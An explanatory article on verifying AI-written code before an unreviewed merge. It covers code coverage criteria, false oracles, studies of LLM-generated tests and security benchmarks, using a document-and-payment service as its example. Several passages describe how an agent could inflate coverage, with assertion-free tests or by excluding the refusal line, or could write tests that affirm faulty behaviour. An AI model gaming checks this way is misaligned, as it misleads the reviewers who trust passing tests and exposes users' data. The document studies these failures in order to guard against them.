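# Test coverage and correctness in verifying the security of AI-generated code

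## What has to be verified before an agent's code is merged unreviewed

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI system that edits a code base, runs tests and fixes its own failures with little human help. Software teams keep their program in a shared repository, and a change takes effect once somebody merges it into the main copy that the team builds and runs. Traditionally, another programmer reads the change first, but in an unreviewed merge the team accepts the agent's change on automated evidence alone.

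The evidence for merging an agent's code unreviewed consists mostly of tests, often with a figure for code coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests execute. How much this evidence has to establish depends on what the program is for. A fault in a page layout does little harm, but a fault in a service that holds private documents or takes payments can show one customer's documents to another or charge a card twice, while everything else appears to work. Verification of such a service must therefore establish that each user can do only what the rules permit and that the stored data stays valid.

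### How an agent produces a change

An agent's work begins when a person gives it a task, which can be anything from a one-line request to a specification of several pages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

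The agent reads the relevant files, breaks the task into steps and edits the code. It writes tests for the new behaviour and runs them, usually along with the repository's existing tests. If a test fails, either the code or the test is wrong, so the agent decides which, changes it and runs all the tests again. When they all pass, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the code that shows the changed lines and a short description. A server then typically reruns the tests and shows a green check if they pass.

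Sion and April (2026), software researchers at the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal, point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that the same agent writes the code and the tests, chooses the expected results and interprets the failures. In their experiment, they gave an agent a specification and a small set of visible tests, which it could see while it worked. The agent wrote a program and further tests of its own, and had at most five rounds to make both the visible tests and its own tests pass. The researchers then ran a set of hidden tests that they had withheld from the agent.

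Some teams start with the tests. Catherine Wu of Anthropic, in a remark that Willison (2025) posted on his blog, described asking Claude to write tests first and then iterate against them. Whether the tests or the code come first, the loop ends when the tests pass. Anthropic's researchers likewise accepted passing tests, or committed work, as evidence that a session had succeeded.

### How much code agents write

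Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic did not define "contribution", which could mean a single line or a whole set of changes, or disclose how much of the code reached production without human edits. On GitHub, the largest host of shared repositories, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's figure measures activity and does not show whether the code was good.

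Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, and Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, but neither number measures how many changes were merged unread. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic told investors its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and that an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change to the company's code before it can merge. Google's engineers must approve the AI-generated code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

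Reviewing agents' code takes time, which gives teams a reason to consider merging it unreviewed. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using the differences in timing and records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but they also lengthened reviews, drew more comments from reviewers and increased the share of changes that needed revision, so part of the gain did not reach the firms' output. Checking is also inconsistent before code is committed. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked their AI-assisted code before committing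 it.

### An example service

One small service serves as the example throughout. It stores documents and takes payments, and Sion and April wrote it for their experiment as a Python program that answers requests in the manner of a web server. Its specification has ten requirements, of which two matter most here:

- **Rule 1:** a user can read only documents they own.
- **Rule 2:** retrying a payment never charges twice.

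The rules apply in the parts of a system where security auditors expect flaws. SRLabs, a security consultancy, finds that flaws concentrate where systems enforce policy, and it lists authorisation, state changes and the movement of money among these places.

### Tests, assertions, oracles and specifications

A test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and checks the outcome. A test for the example service might look like this:

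```python
def test_owner_can_read_document():
    doc = service.store(user="alice", text="Lease, flat 4")
    reply = service.read(user="alice", document=doc)
    assert reply.status == 200
    assert reply.text == "Lease, flat 4"
```

The first two lines inside the test store a document for Alice and then request it on her behalf. The last two are assertions, which compare what happened with what should have happened and fail the test if they differ. The first assertion checks for the status code 200, which web servers use to signal success, and the second checks for the text that Alice stored. Without the assertions, the test would still run the storing and reading code, but it would pass unless that code crashed.

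Testers call the source of a test's expected values the oracle. Sion and April define a test as a pair (x, o), where x is an input or a sequence of interactions and o is an oracle, and a test suite as a finite set of such pairs. In the test above, the oracle is easy to find because a reader should get back what she stored. It is harder to find when the right answer is a matter of policy. For example, if the service has to ignore case, the programmer needs to know whether that extends to Greek letters or to an accented É. A programmer who guesses wrong writes a false oracle, one that rejects correct behaviour.

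A test's expected values should come from the specification, the statement of what the program must do, and someone has to write that specification independently of the code. If a tester instead uses the program's own output as the expected value, the test will pass even when the program is faulty. SRLabs reports a related weakness in AI-written business logic, the code that carries out an organisation's own rules. This code compiles and passes its tests, but often lacks an explanation of intent that a person is responsible for. Reviewers then have to work out what a change is supposed to do before they can judge whether it is safe.

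A specification can itself be incomplete. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in the specification of the documents service, including how to treat capitals outside the basic English alphabet. A plainer example they give is whether an administrator may read all documents. Rule 1 currently forbids administrators from reading documents they don't own, but the organisation running the service may well want to allow it, say for answering support calls. More tests cannot settle which the organisation wants, so a person has to decide and write the answer down.

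### Who is asking, and what they may do

Rule 1 involves two checks that people often confuse, authentication and authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request. The service may ask for a password and then issue a token, a string of characters that the user's browser sends with each later request as proof of identity. Authorisation determines whether an identified user may perform a given action on a given object. In the example service, users may read only the documents they own.

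Suppose Bob signs in with his own password and then asks for document 1042, which belongs to Alice. Authentication correctly succeeds because he is Bob, but the authorisation check should refuse his request. If the service sends him the document anyway, it has a flaw called broken access control, which means it lets a user do something the authorisation rule forbids. This flaw can expose every lease in the database to Bob even if the login page works correctly.

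Sion and April keep the two checks separate when they break rule 1 into claims that a test could refute. Two claims concern authentication: the service returns no document to anyone who has not signed in, and it rejects expired tokens. The third is the ownership rule: for any two different users A and B, no request by A returns a document that belongs to B. They name the routes by which a document might leak: a direct request, a list, search results, a later page of a long list or an exported file. The fourth claim goes somewhat beyond ownership, because it requires that the service never return a deleted document, even to its owner.

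### Valid data

Rule 2 concerns data integrity, meaning that stored data changes only in valid ways and always satisfies its stated rules. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the program can reach. The invariant behind rule 2 is that each payment has at most one charge.

A service can charge a customer twice without any attacker being involved. The customer presses "pay", the service charges the card and records the transaction, and then the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The app can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the service, so it sends the request again. If the service treats the second request as new, it charges the card again. Each record is well formed, with a real customer and a correct amount, and the fault only shows when one looks at them together. Sion and April's sample violation of the rule is this sequence of payment,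 timeout and retry, which ends with two transactions in the database.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. The app attaches a unique key to the payment and sends the same key with every retry. If the service has already handled that payment, it returns the earlier result without charging again. The specification must still settle details such as what the key is tied to. Sion and April's version ties it to the user rather than the login session, so a customer who signs out and back in between two attempts is still charged only once.

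From here on, "data integrity" means the validity of the stored records. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) uses a similar term, "software and data integrity failures", for a different problem in the 2021 edition of its widely used list of the main risks to web applications. OWASP's category covers programs that trust code or data without checking where it came from or whether somebody has altered it. Typical cases are an update that installs itself without a check of its digital signature, and a dependency (a library that a program borrows from elsewhere) that an attacker has tampered with. The two problems are separate, since a service could verify the signature on every update and still charge a customer twice.

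### Every possible request

Rule 1 covers every pair of users, every document and every route to it. Rule 2 covers every payment and any number of retries, whatever else happens in between. But a test suite makes a finite and usually small number of requests. Sion and April's hidden suite for the whole documents service, for example, has 39 tests.

If the service has 1,000 users with ten private documents each, it must stop every user from reading the 9,990 documents that belong to others. That makes 9,990,000 forbidden combinations of user and document for direct requests alone, and search and export add more cases. The outcome of a request can also depend on what happened before it, such as a deletion, an expired token or a payment that timed out, so the cases to consider are sequences of requests, which can be any length.

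Code coverage records which lines of code the tests run, not which pairs of user and document they check. The function that answers a direct request for a document may be about six lines long, and those lines handle all 9,990,000 forbidden pairs as well as the 10,000 permitted ones.

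## What code coverage counts and what it leaves out

A code coverage percentage depends on which parts of a program the tool counts. Testers have defined several criteria, which count anything from single statements to whole paths through a program. Their definitions use two terms. A decision is a complete true-or-false expression that determines what the program does next, such as the expression after an `if`. A condition is a simple true-or-false expression inside a decision, and a decision may join several conditions with "and" or "or".

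| Criterion | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | statements executed ÷ executable statements |
| Branch (or decision) coverage | decision outcomes taken ÷ possible outcomes, two for each `if` |
| Condition coverage | condition values seen ÷ possible values, two for each condition |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | conditions shown to change the decision's outcome on their own ÷ all conditions |
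| Multiple condition coverage | combinations of condition values tried ÷ 2ⁿ, for a decision with n conditions |
| Path coverage | routes followed from entry to exit ÷ possible routes |

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) define all of these except path coverage in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, which they wrote for people who develop or approve aircraft software.

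Statement coverage is the weakest kind of code coverage. *Branch coverage measurement*, part of the manual for the widely used Python tool coverage.py, gives an example function that sets y to 10 if x is true and then returns y. One call with a true x executes every line, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is lower because the test never skips the assignment. The function crashes on that untested branch, because y never gets a value if x is false. With branch measurement on, coverage.py combines lines and branches into a single percentage.

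Path coverage requires far more tests than branch coverage. A function with ten independent `if` statements in a row has 20 branches, and two tests can cover them all, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. The same function has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Each possible number of loop repetitions is also a separate path, so code with a loop may have an unlimited number of paths. In *Flaws in coverage measurement*, Batchelder (2007) describes a loop that goes wrong only when it runs a prime number of times.

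A coverage figure nearly always refers to statements or branches. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014) found in *Coverage and Its Discontents* that modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) was the only other criterion used much outside research, and they attributed that use to aviation regulators. The C compilers GCC and Clang have since added support for MC/DC.

### Four tests for a rule with three conditions

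Suppose an agent writes a rule into the documents service that lets a user read a document if they own it, or if they are an administrator and the document is not archived. The decision has three conditions, which give 2³ = 8 combinations of values.

Branch coverage needs only two of these tests. In one, the owner reads a document, and in the other, a user who is neither the owner nor an administrator asks for it and is refused. Together they make the decision come out both true and false. Neither test involves an administrator, so both would also pass if the rule allowed only the owner.

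Tests can achieve full condition coverage without the service ever refusing a request. For example, one test might use an archived document and an owner who is not an administrator, and another a document that is not archived and an administrator who is not the owner. Across the two tests, each condition is both true and false (if one counts conditions that Python doesn't evaluate because earlier ones have already decided the result), but the service grants both requests.

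MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition matters. For every condition there must be two tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Owner | Administrator | Not archived | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | granted |
| 2 | no | no | yes | refused |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | granted |
| 4 | no | yes | no | refused |

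Tests 1 and 2 differ only in ownership, tests 2 and 3 only in administrator status, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the document is archived. MC/DC requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ.

These four tests don't show that administrators should have access. Rule 1 forbids it, so the expected result of test 3 should be a refusal. If the tester takes the expected result from the specification, the test will fail and expose the conflict, but if the tester takes it from the code, the expected result will be "granted" and the test will pass. MC/DC is 100% either way, because it depends on the values the conditions took, not on the result the tester expected. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a warning from aviation guidance that people who write tests from the code tend to treat its actual output as the expected result.

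Running all eight combinations would not settle the question either, but it is worth doing for a rule this small because the eight tests are short. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC for cases where running every combination is impractical.

### Full coverage of an insecure function

In the example service, the following function could answer direct requests for a document:

```python
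def read(user, document):
    doc = documents.get(document)
    if doc is None:
        return Reply(404)
    return Reply(200, doc.text)
```

It looks the document up, returns the status code 404 ("not found") if there is no such document, and otherwise returns the text. The earlier test in which Alice reads her own lease executes the lookup, the `if` and the last line. A second test covers the rest:

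```python
def test_missing_document():
    reply = service.read(user="alice", document="no-such-id")
    assert reply.status == 404
```

Both tests pass, and both contain sensible assertions. Together they execute all 4 statements and take both branches, so coverage is 100% by either measure. (The statement count leaves out the `def` line, which Python executes when it loads the file.) Yet any user can read any document, because the function never uses the value of `user`.

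The repair takes two lines:

```python
def read(user, document):
    doc = documents.get(document)
    if doc is None:
        return Reply(404)
    if doc.owner != user:
        return Reply(403)
    return Reply(200, doc.text)
```

Status code 403 means "forbidden". The same two tests still pass, but neither makes a request that the service should refuse, so the new `return` never runs. Coverage falls to 5 of 6 statements (83%) and 3 of 4 branches (75%). Coverage.py's combined figure is 8 of 10 (80%).

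The secure version therefore has lower coverage than the insecure one. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that many developers are satisfied when their tests cover 80% to 90% of statements or branches. A team that required 90% would accept the insecure function, which shows Alice's lease to everybody, and reject the secure one.

An agent can restore the figure with one more test:

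```python
def test_stranger_reads_document():
    doc = service.store(user="alice", text="Lease, flat 4")
    service.read(user="bob", document=doc)
```

Bob's request runs the refusal code, and coverage returns to 6 of 6 statements and 4 of 4 branches. But the test has no assertion, so it passes whether Bob receives a refusal or the lease. If a later edit deleted the ownership check, all three tests would still pass and coverage would still be 100%.

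The figure can also rise without any new test. Coverage.py lets a programmer exclude a line from the count by adding a comment to it. If the agent excludes the refusal, coverage.py also stops counting both branches of the ownership check, because it does not count a conditional as a branch when one of its outcomes is excluded. The original two tests then cover 5 of 5 statements and 2 of 2 branches.

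Coding style can also affect coverage, even when no one is trying to inflate it. Instead of using an `if`, the function could call a library routine that raises an exception when the user is not the owner. *Coverage Counters*, part of the manual for the Java coverage tool JaCoCo, states that exception handling does not count as a branch. In a Java version of the service, Alice's permitted request would execute the library call, so the read function could reach full coverage even if no test made it refuse a request.

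### What coverage cannot detect

The missing ownership check is a fault of omission, meaning the program is wrong because it lacks something. Marick's *Faults of Omission* (2000) describes omissions in code, design and requirements. A coverage tool cannot detect any of them because it can only count code that exists. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example of a function call with three possible results: success, a fatal error and a recoverable error. The code that follows handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and the fatal error together give 100% coverage. Only a test for the recoverable error exposes the fault, but that test looks redundant because it does not increase coverage.

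Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was an omission of this kind. OpenSSL did not check a request's stated length against the actual length of its contents, so it could send back whatever was next to them in the server's memory. Attackers used the flaw to enter the network of an American hospital company and obtain data on an estimated 4.5 million patients. The repair took only a few lines. Wheeler concludes that even 100% coverage by the usual measures would not have been enough to prevent Heartbleed, because coverage tools find untested code and the missing check was never written.

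Stricter criteria have the same limitation. If the agent had left "not archived" out of the administrator rule, the decision would have two conditions and MC/DC would need three tests, none of which would have to involve an archived document.

Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks the result of the code it runs. Teamscale's *What does Code Coverage Really Mean?* points out that a team could remove every assertion from its tests without changing their coverage. Coverage is therefore only an upper limit on what the tests can detect, since they cannot find faults in code they never run and may miss faults in code they do run. Even a failing test can count towards coverage. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* that a tool may record the lines that ran before a wrong assertion failed.

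Code coverage counts a line as covered once it has run, regardless of how many times it runs or with what values. Wheeler gives the example of a trivial program that adds two 64-bit integers. A single test can execute the whole program, which has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Likewise, Bob's single refused request completes coverage of the ownership check, although it tries only one of the millions of forbidden pairs.

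The values that tests leave out are often unusual ones. Shi and colleagues had four language models write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran successfully, only 34.8% of the cases that called for a null (Java's marker for a missing value) included one. The share was 23.8% for negative numbers and above 93% for true-or-false values. Their example is a check for whether a text is null or empty. An empty text and an ordinary one produce both outcomes, so branch coverage is complete without a null. MC/DC would require the null, because the null condition has to determine the outcome at least once.

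In other cases, no coverage criterion requires a test with the dangerous value. Suppose the documents service sets a document's owner to `None`, Python's null value, when the owner closes their account, and a request from somebody who has not signed in also has `None` as its user. The check `doc.owner != user` is then false, so the visitor can read the document. The check has only one condition, so Alice's request and Bob's already give it full branch coverage and full MC/DC.

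The order and timing of requests can matter as much as their contents. Suppose the payment function looks for the idempotency key first and records a new key only after charging the card. A test that makes a payment and another that retries it afterwards together execute every statement, branch and path in the function. But a retry may arrive while the first request is still waiting for the card company. Neither request then finds a recorded key, so both charge the card. Each request follows a path that the tests covered, but the fault occurs only when the two requests overlap.

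Finally, the rule that protects the data may not be in the program's code. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said that he had written none of the code and that AI had built the site from his idea of its architecture. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases that a web page can query directly. The page sends a key that any visitor can find in its source code. This is safe if the developer has switched on Row Level Security, a database feature whose policies decide which rows each requester may read or change. Without it, the key gives any visitor access to the whole database.

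Researchers at the security company Wiz found the key within minutes of browsing the site, according to the company's *Hacking Moltbook*. When they requested a few rows from the table of agents, the database returned the agents' login credentials. With the policies in place, it would have returned an empty list or an error. About 4.75 million records were open to anyone, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords to other services.

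The researchers could also change data, and they could still edit a live post after Moltbook's first repairs had blocked access to the sensitive tables. Moltbook secured the last exposed tables at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted the site. Wiz traced the exposure to a single configuration setting.

Wiz does not describe Moltbook's tests, but even full coverage of the site's code could not have revealed this flaw. The setting is not a statement in the program, and a request sent straight to the database runs none of the program's functions. Many teams also test against a simplified database stand-in that has no access policies. To find the flaw, a test would have had to send the researchers' request to the real configuration and check that it was refused.

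### When coverage is informative

Tests that never execute an authorisation check have not tested it. In the repaired read function, the coverage report lists `return Reply(403)` as never run, so no test has received a refusal from this function. A reviewer learns more from that line than from the 80% figure. Low coverage can also be a sign of wider neglect. Fowler's *Test Coverage* quotes Marick's view that a part of a test suite that is weak in a way coverage can detect is probably also weak in ways it cannot.

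Measuring coverage would probably have exposed a flaw in Apple's software for encrypted connections. The software should have verified a server's digital signature, but a programmer or an automatic merge had duplicated the line `goto fail`. The extra copy made the program skip the remaining checks and report success, so an attacker could impersonate a secure website. Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, dates the flaw to iOS 6, which Apple released in September 2012 and did not repair until February 2014. No test could have executed the skipped lines, so full statement coverage was impossible, and trying to reach it would have led developers to the extra line. Wheeler thinks that noticing an unexpected fall in coverage would probably have been enough to find the flaw. An article in ACM Queue also concluded that coverage data would have highlighted the unreachable code.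 Unlike Heartbleed, where a check was missing, this flaw involved a check that was present but never ran.

DO-178C, the standard for software on civil aircraft, sets the coverage criterion according to the harm a failure could do. Level A software, whose failure Rapita Systems lists as catastrophic, needs modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Level B (hazardous) needs decision coverage, and level C (major) needs statement coverage. All three levels require 100% coverage, according to LDRA's *DO-178C & Structural Coverage Analysis* (2025).

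The standard requires MC/DC because aircraft software contains decisions with too many conditions to test every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. Most had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests, which would take less than half a second.

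Aircraft developers do not treat the coverage percentage as proof that the software is correct. They write their tests from the requirements, check that every requirement has tests, and only then measure how much of the code those tests executed. Unexecuted code may point to a missing test or an incomplete requirement, or it may do something nobody asked for. The developers write any additional tests from the requirements too. An agent told to raise coverage can easily start from an unexecuted line instead, find an input that reaches it, and copy the expected result from what the code does. As Hayhurst and colleagues explain, tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the code fails to implement, such as the ownership check missing from the first version of `read`.

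## Whether coverage and passing tests predict correct, secure code

A coverage figure cannot prove that a program is correct, but it would still be useful if test suites with higher coverage usually found more faults. Researchers have measured whether they do, and also whether code that passes its functional tests, which check that a program does what it is supposed to do, is usually secure. These two questions need separate answers, because a suite can find many faults without testing any attacks, and a program can do everything its users ask and still be vulnerable.

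### Two studies from 2014

Researchers need many test suites and many known faults to find out whether coverage predicts how well a suite finds faults. Real faults are scarce, so most studies make artificial ones. A tool makes copies of the program, each with one small change, such as `!=` to `==`. Each copy is called a mutant, and a suite kills it if at least one test fails on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, excluding those that behave the same as the original program.

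Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used the developers' tests for five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines of code. They randomly drew 31,000 smaller suites from these tests, 1,000 at each size from three tests upwards, and measured each suite's coverage and mutation score. They correlated the two using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if ranking the suites by coverage and by mutation score gives the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

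When suites of all sizes were pooled, the correlation between statement coverage and effectiveness was between 0.81 and 0.95 in all five systems. Among suites with the same number of tests, it was always lower. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. A suite of 300 tests usually runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of 30, so much of the apparent link between coverage and effectiveness came from the number of tests.

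Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured how closely a suite checks the code it runs, using a score that counts only the mutants in that code. When suite size was fixed, this score generally had a low correlation with coverage. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even when size was ignored, because the suites with higher coverage ran a lot of code in which they killed few mutants. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but that developers should not make it a quality target.

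*Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), presented at the same conference, reported something close to the opposite. It compared 232 Java projects from GitHub, using the one test suite that each project's developers had written. Statement coverage accounted for 94% of the variation in mutation score across projects (R² = 0.94), and branch coverage accounted for 92%. Neither project size nor test suite size improved the prediction from statement coverage. For suites that a tool had generated at random, statement coverage accounted for 72% of the variation.

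The 94% somewhat overstates how well coverage predicts mutation score. Gopinath and colleagues made their fitted line pass through zero, which is reasonable because tests that run no code cannot kill any mutants, but R² tends to be higher for such a line than for an ordinary one. Part of the relationship is also arithmetic, because a mutant in code that no test runs always survives. A project with 30% coverage therefore cannot have a mutation score much above 30%. Inozemtseva and Holmes also objected that coverage and suite size rise together, so once the statistical model includes coverage, adding size improves it little even if size matters a great deal.

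The two results are compatible because one compares test suites of different sizes and the other compares suites of the same size. Coverage can help a developer judge whether a project's tests are thorough, since suites with low coverage usually kill few mutants, whatever the reason. It is much less useful for choosing between two suites of the same size, because that comparison excludes the benefit of adding tests, which is how people normally raise coverage. An agent can also raise coverage with a test that asserts nothing, like Bob's unchecked request for Alice's lease. When someone pursues high coverage for its own sake, the comparison at fixed size is probably the better guide to what they will gain.

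### Test suites written by language models

Both studies from 2014 relied on mutants, and neither could include tests written by language models. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with 11 language models and real faults. They took the faults from Defects4J, a collection from open-source Java projects that includes both the faulty code and the developers' repaired version. Each model wrote tests for both versions of 318 faulty methods (Java's word for functions). Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The resulting 13 settings produced 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests.

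A test suite counted as finding a fault if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. The figures below are correlations between branch coverage and the share of faults found when the models wrote their tests from the repaired version. They are values of Pearson's r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Comparison | Correlation (r) |
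|---|---|
| Between models, all tests | 0.861 |
| Between models, 3 tests per method | 0.679 |
| Between models, 5 tests per method | 0.855 |
| Between models, 10 tests per method | 0.858 |
| Samples from all models pooled | 0.385 |
| Samples from a single model | typically below 0.2 |

To compare models, Zhao and colleagues averaged each setting's coverage over all the methods and compared it with the share of faults its tests found. Tests from settings with higher branch coverage found clearly more faults. Statement coverage (0.617) and modified condition coverage (0.573), which is related to MC/DC, were less informative than branch coverage. The mutation score (0.863) was no more informative than branch coverage, although it takes far more computing to obtain.

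Holding the number of tests constant made little difference, unlike in Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 study. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how the suites were created. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests from a pool for the whole project, so larger suites automatically covered more of the program. A language model writes a suite for one method, and the number of tests probably reflects how many different behaviours that method has.

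The correlation of 0.861 rests on only 13 points, and two of the models supply two points each. Even if all 13 were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.96. Adding up all the branches instead of averaging the methods gives more weight to methods with many branches and lowers the correlation to 0.542, which narrowly misses statistical significance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the code is Java.

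A team deciding whether to merge a change usually has one agent and wants to know whether the current tests are good. The last row of the table comes closest to that situation. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods, with their test suites, from the output of a single model. The draws with higher average coverage found hardly more faults than the others. Raising coverage on a particular method may still help, because each draw contained different methods and averages over 100 of them vary little. But a team already familiar with its agent can learn little from a coverage figure about whether this batch of tests is better than the last.

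### Tests written from faulty code

All the correlations above come from tests that the models wrote while looking at correct code. When Zhao and colleagues had the models write tests from the faulty versions, the link between coverage and faults found was weak in every comparison, including the one between models. (They call a correlation weak if it is below 0.4.)

One of the faults shows why. A method in the library Apache Commons Lang should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types of object that hold text, among them `String` and `StringBuilder`, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" whichever types hold it. The faulty version passes the work to a comparison built into `String`, which returns false whenever the other object is not also a `String`. The same model, with the same instructions, wrote these two assertions:

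```java
// after reading the correct version
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// after reading the faulty version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model treated the faulty behaviour as intended and wrote a test that requires it. The test uses the input that exposes the fault and executes the faulty line, so the line counts as covered. But the test passes on the faulty program and will fail once somebody repairs it, which makes it a false oracle. Higher coverage cannot help, because running more of a faulty program gives a model more faulty behaviour to copy.

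The same could happen in the documents service. A model given the first version of `read`, which has no ownership check, could easily infer that any user may read any document and write a test asserting that Bob receives status 200 and the text of Alice's lease.

Whether coverage is informative therefore depends on what the tests are for. Suppose an agent adds tests to a payment module that has worked for years, so that later changes don't break it. The team has good reason to believe the code is correct, so a model whose tests reach high branch coverage is a sensible choice. But if the agent has just written the module, nobody knows yet whether the code is correct, and the purpose of the tests is to check. Most changes that a team would like to merge unreviewed include such new code.

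### Faults that tests trigger but do not report

People wrote the faulty code in Defects4J. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied code and tests that were both written by language models. They had five models produce 233,300 solutions to short Python programming tasks, half of them from descriptions that earlier researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. They identified 73,785 faulty programs by comparing each solution's output with that of a reference solution.

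Hamidi and colleagues then distinguished between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and detects the fault if its assertion also rejects the wrong result. They had a model generate a pool of tests for each faulty program and picked tests from the pool at random, keeping each one that raised coverage, until the selection covered as much as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for every fault and every criterion.

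| Criterion for selecting tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

The choice of criterion made little difference. Under all three, the tests missed more than 90% of the faults they triggered because their assertions accepted the wrong output.

The detection rate covers only AI-written faults that are hard to trigger. Hamidi and colleagues removed 43,272 faults that were easy to trigger, more than half of the total, and kept only the hardest remaining fault for each task and model. This left 6,066 faults, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. These faults are the most likely to survive ordinary testing, so they matter when code is merged without review, but a typical fault would be easier to catch.

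Hamidi and colleagues also hid the faulty code from a model and asked it to write the assertion using only the task description and an input that triggered the fault. Detection by the suites selected for their mutation score improved by 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%. This supports the explanation that the models had been copying the behaviour of the faulty code. However, the detection rates of the suites selected for coverage did not change, even though better assertions should help any suite that triggers the fault, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

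### Scoring function and security together

Checking whether working code is secure requires a different kind of measurement. Early security benchmarks searched model-written code for known insecure patterns without running it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method can miss many weaknesses. In one benchmark, an automatic analyser found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of GitHub Copilot's programs, while people who read the same programs found it in 73.84%.

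The early benchmarks also did not check whether the code worked, so a program could get a perfect security score by doing nothing. In the documents service, this function would never leak a document:

```python
def read(user, document):
    return Reply(403)
```

A program may correctly refuse an unauthorized user but also wrongly refuse an authorized one. Joint scoring deals with this by running functional and security tests on the same program and counting it only if it passes both.

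| Version of `read` | Owner receives her document | Stranger is refused | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the text to anyone | yes | no | no |
| Refuses everyone | no | yes | no |
| Checks the owner first | yes | yes | yes |

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, applied the idea to complete server applications. Its creators attacked only the applications that passed the functional tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded against around half of them.

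The functionality-security gap is the functional score minus the joint score. Suppose a model writes 100 versions of `read`, of which 80 give owners their documents and 60 of those 80 also refuse strangers. The functional score is 0.80, the joint score is 0.60 and the gap is 0.20. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure, which here is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

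Researchers often report scores for several attempts at a task. If p of n sampled programs pass, the chance that a random selection of k programs includes at least one that passes is

1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With one attempt this is simply p/n. With more attempts it can look much better: if just one program in 100 is both working and secure, the joint score is 0.01 for one attempt and 0.50 for fifty. The score for fifty attempts shows whether a model is capable of writing a secure program at all. An agent normally proposes one change, so the score for a single attempt is the one that bears on merging.

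### The gap in successive models

Santos de Moura and colleagues measured the gap between working code and secure code in 32 models from seven families: Google, OpenAI, Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. They tested three successive releases from each family, the newest from August 2026, and where possible both the flagship and a smaller, cheaper model. They used CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task outlines a single function that involves a security risk, without mentioning security. The researchers collected 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in total, and ran each program against functional tests and an input designed to attack it.

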